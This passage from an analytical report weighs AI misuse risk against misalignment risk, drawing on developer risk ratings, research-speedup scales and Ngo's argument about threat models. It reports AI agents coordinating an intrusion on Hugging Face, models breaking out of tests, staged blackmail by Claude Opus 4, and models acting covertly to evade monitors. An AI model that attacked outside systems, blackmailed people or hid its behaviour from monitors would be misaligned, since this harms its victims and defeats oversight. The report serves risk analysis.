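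The years without a catastrophe don't do much to test the forecasts either. The higher figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey is a 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. At that rate, the chance of getting through the eighteen months after May 2025 without one would be about 97.8%. At the survey's baseline of 0.3% a year, it would be about 99.6%. The absence of such an epidemic would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without one.

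Incidents are more informative about particular steps in a forecast. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can coordinate against an outside organisation without a person ordering it, and Anthropic's late discovery shows that a developer can miss such behaviour for some time. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from these incidents would require knowing how often a small breach grows into a large one, and there is very little data on that.

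### Anthropic's policy and ratings

The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy treated misalignment mostly as a future concern. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly against high-stakes human misuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, alongside two for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research.

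Anthropic says a model reaches the misalignment threshold when people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. The model must also plausibly be able to use these advantages for sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

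The previous policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned goals, and explain how it had reduced them, once a model crossed the AI research threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced that policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It found the judgement increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

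Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk stayed at "very low" for most of a year. The table combines Bowman and colleagues' report, the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and August 2026 Risk Report.

| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
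| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Current models, including the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

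The calculation behind the rating explains how the risk can be low when misalignment is already known to occur. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment in particular situations. The total risk is then

R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ,

where, for each kind i, p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For known misalignment, p is high because Anthropic has seen examples. Its argument depends on h and u being low.

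Most of Anthropic's argument also depends on its claim that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Its evidence is largely from tests in which models struggle to reason or act without leaving signs. In thezvi's view, these tests give limited assurance because a model good at acting covertly might also recognise them. He also doubts that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model in time, given how late it found the three intrusions. If he is right, u is higher than Anthropic assumes.

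rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that no category rose above "low". Misalignment and known biological weapons now have the same rating. This is the closest any developer has come to rating the two risks side by side, but it doesn't imply a crossover. "Low" is a range of unstated width, and one risk could be several times the other within it. The ratings also describe residual risk from one company's models. And as thezvi objects, hacking isn't among the report's main threat models, although it accounts for much of the misuse on record.

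### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 mostly concerned hacking. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of a later model, Astra, because it could not rule out the next level, "Critical". On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, about seven months after the first "High" model.

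This threshold doesn't separate misuse from misalignment, because the ability to break into well-protected systems helps both a criminal directing a model and a model getting out of a test environment. The safeguards against the two risks differ, though. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which keeps most criminals from using them but wouldn't have stopped the July attack, because the agents were already inside the company.

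### Current models on the Redwood scale

Redwood Research estimated misalignment risk at three levels of research speedup from AI, the lowest of which was 3x. Current models appear to fall below that level. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Its policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the fastest pace the company had sustained, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Twice as much work per researcher is not enough. If a year at the earlier pace multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

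METR estimated in October that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, which suggests Anthropic may be close to its own threshold for automated research. Lifland and colleagues estimated AI's own contribution at 1.7x overall, which implies about 2.4x for algorithms alone.

Redwood Research gives no figure below 3x. Extending the line from the worked example, this report calculates a misalignment risk of about 0.06% at 1.7x and 0.14% at 2.4x. AI-assisted biological misuse, at 1.2% a year, would add that much risk in about three to six weeks. Unless AI passes through its current level faster than that, misuse is still the larger risk.

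This result holds only for unweighted figures with no safeguards on either side. If a takeover counts as ten times as bad as the epidemic and AI takes a year to go from 3x to 10x, the crossover is at 2.2x, which is within the range for late 2026. If a takeover counts as 30 times as bad, AI has already passed the crossover.

### Whether research speed is the right measure

The case against using this scale is that a model's opportunity to do harm depends on what people let it do, and a company can trust AI with a lot before AI speeds up its research much. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. According to Axios, the company also uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for agentic work and generating data. Even if shortages of computing power held research to twice its old speed for years, a misaligned model could still gain more access every month.

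Redwood Research gave growing trust as one of its three reasons for expecting risk to rise, but assumed that trust and research speed would rise roughly together. Anthropic's misalignment threshold refers directly to reliance, access and deception, so a model could reach it at any research speed multiplier.

Measurements of research speed are also uncertain. In its August report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements in its models. Model 2 scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, a gap that thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of replacing Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A forecaster who relied on the general index would miss most of that gain. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the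 Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research.

*AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an assessment of models released early that year, argues that misalignment has arrived before the abilities that were expected to cause it. It puts misalignment in real models at least 18 months ahead of Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario, citing experiments in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84–96% of cases. But none of 16 Anthropic evaluators thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

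Comparing real models to Agent-4 in *AI 2027* overstates what the experiments found. Blackmail in a staged experiment shows only that a model will do something harmful under certain conditions, while Agent-4 has lasting goals and actively hides them. *AI 2027* also describes models lying in staged tests as early as Agent-1, so on that point events are roughly on the scenario's schedule.

The 2026 incidents suggest that misalignment began at a lower capability level than the scenario implied. This roughly matches Redwood Research's expectation that serious misalignment would become plausible well before most of the risk arrived. An AI that breaks into a website during a test is still far from being able to take over, and many such incidents are consistent with a risk of 0.1%.

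Only a large error in the scale would change which risk is greater. At 2x, the extended line gives a misalignment risk of about 0.09%. If AI stayed near that level for a year, the true figure would have to be about 13 times higher to match the risk from biological misuse. An error of that size is possible, since the original figures are one researcher's guesses. But the misuse figure leaves out hacking, and including it would make the required error even larger.

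### Whether the two risks are still distinct

A different objection applies to every estimate of the crossover, because each one separates misuse from misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers drop this distinction. A person misuses an AI tool step by step, he argued, but can misuse an AI agent by giving it a goal and leaving it to work alone. The agent then behaves much like one that chose the goal itself, "except for the very first bit".

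Ngo argued that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring what users ask for requires many of the same tools as monitoring what models do. A model that secretly waits for a chance to pursue its own goals resembles one with a hidden trigger planted by a person, because both behave normally until they receive a particular input. A harmful message from one AI to another is similar to a jailbreak written by a human.

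Ngo also thought the distinction between misuse and misalignment was unhelpful for policy, because the identity of the actor matters more. Openly released models look harmful if terrorists are the main biological danger, but if governments are, those models might help defenders, and the governments would have powerful AI anyway. Likewise, a misaligned model on a single server is a very different problem from one that an army uses widely. Ngo suggested thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Policymakers would usually not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

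The events of 2026 support the first part of his argument. In the Russian espionage campaign, people picked the targets and agents did much of the rest, while in the Hugging Face attack agents did everything. A victim of either would see much the same thing, an automated intruder looking for a way in, and could use the same defences.

Anthropic's failures also had poor monitoring in common. Its contractor platforms did not record flagged conversations, and nobody noticed its models' intrusions when they happened. Better records would have helped with both, as expected from Ngo's argument.

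Ngo's idea of a misaligned coalition fits these cases less well, because neither group was trying to seize power. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money, and the OpenAI agents were apparently trying to find out how a test worked. The category better suits the much larger dangers that might come later, such as officials and AI systems working together to take over a government.

The main reply to Ngo is that the safeguards that work depend on whether a malicious user took the first step. Anthropic ended the espionage and extortion campaigns by banning accounts, and it could try to prevent others by training Claude to refuse malicious requests. Neither measure helps when there is no malicious user. For an agent in a company's own test, the developer has to cut off its internet access, watch its behaviour and find out why its training produced that behaviour. Even perfect protection against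 misaligned agents would not stop a well-aligned model from obeying a spy.

In Anthropic's 2026 policy, the safeguards against misuse and misalignment differ most for weaker models and increasingly overlap as models become more capable. For models that can help with known weapons, the recommendations cover jailbreaks and theft. For misaligned models, they cover internal access, code review and evidence about the model's tendencies. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends both sets. It plans to keep records of all critical development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both employees and AI systems.

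The first step also affects how often each danger arises, and a crossover estimate compares those rates. Misuse depends on how many people want to cause harm and can access a capable model, while misalignment depends on training, which all copies of a model share. A flaw that leads one copy to attack could therefore affect thousands at once, as in the Hugging Face attack, where more than half of the agents took part. A forecaster who merged the two risks would still need to estimate their rates separately before adding them.
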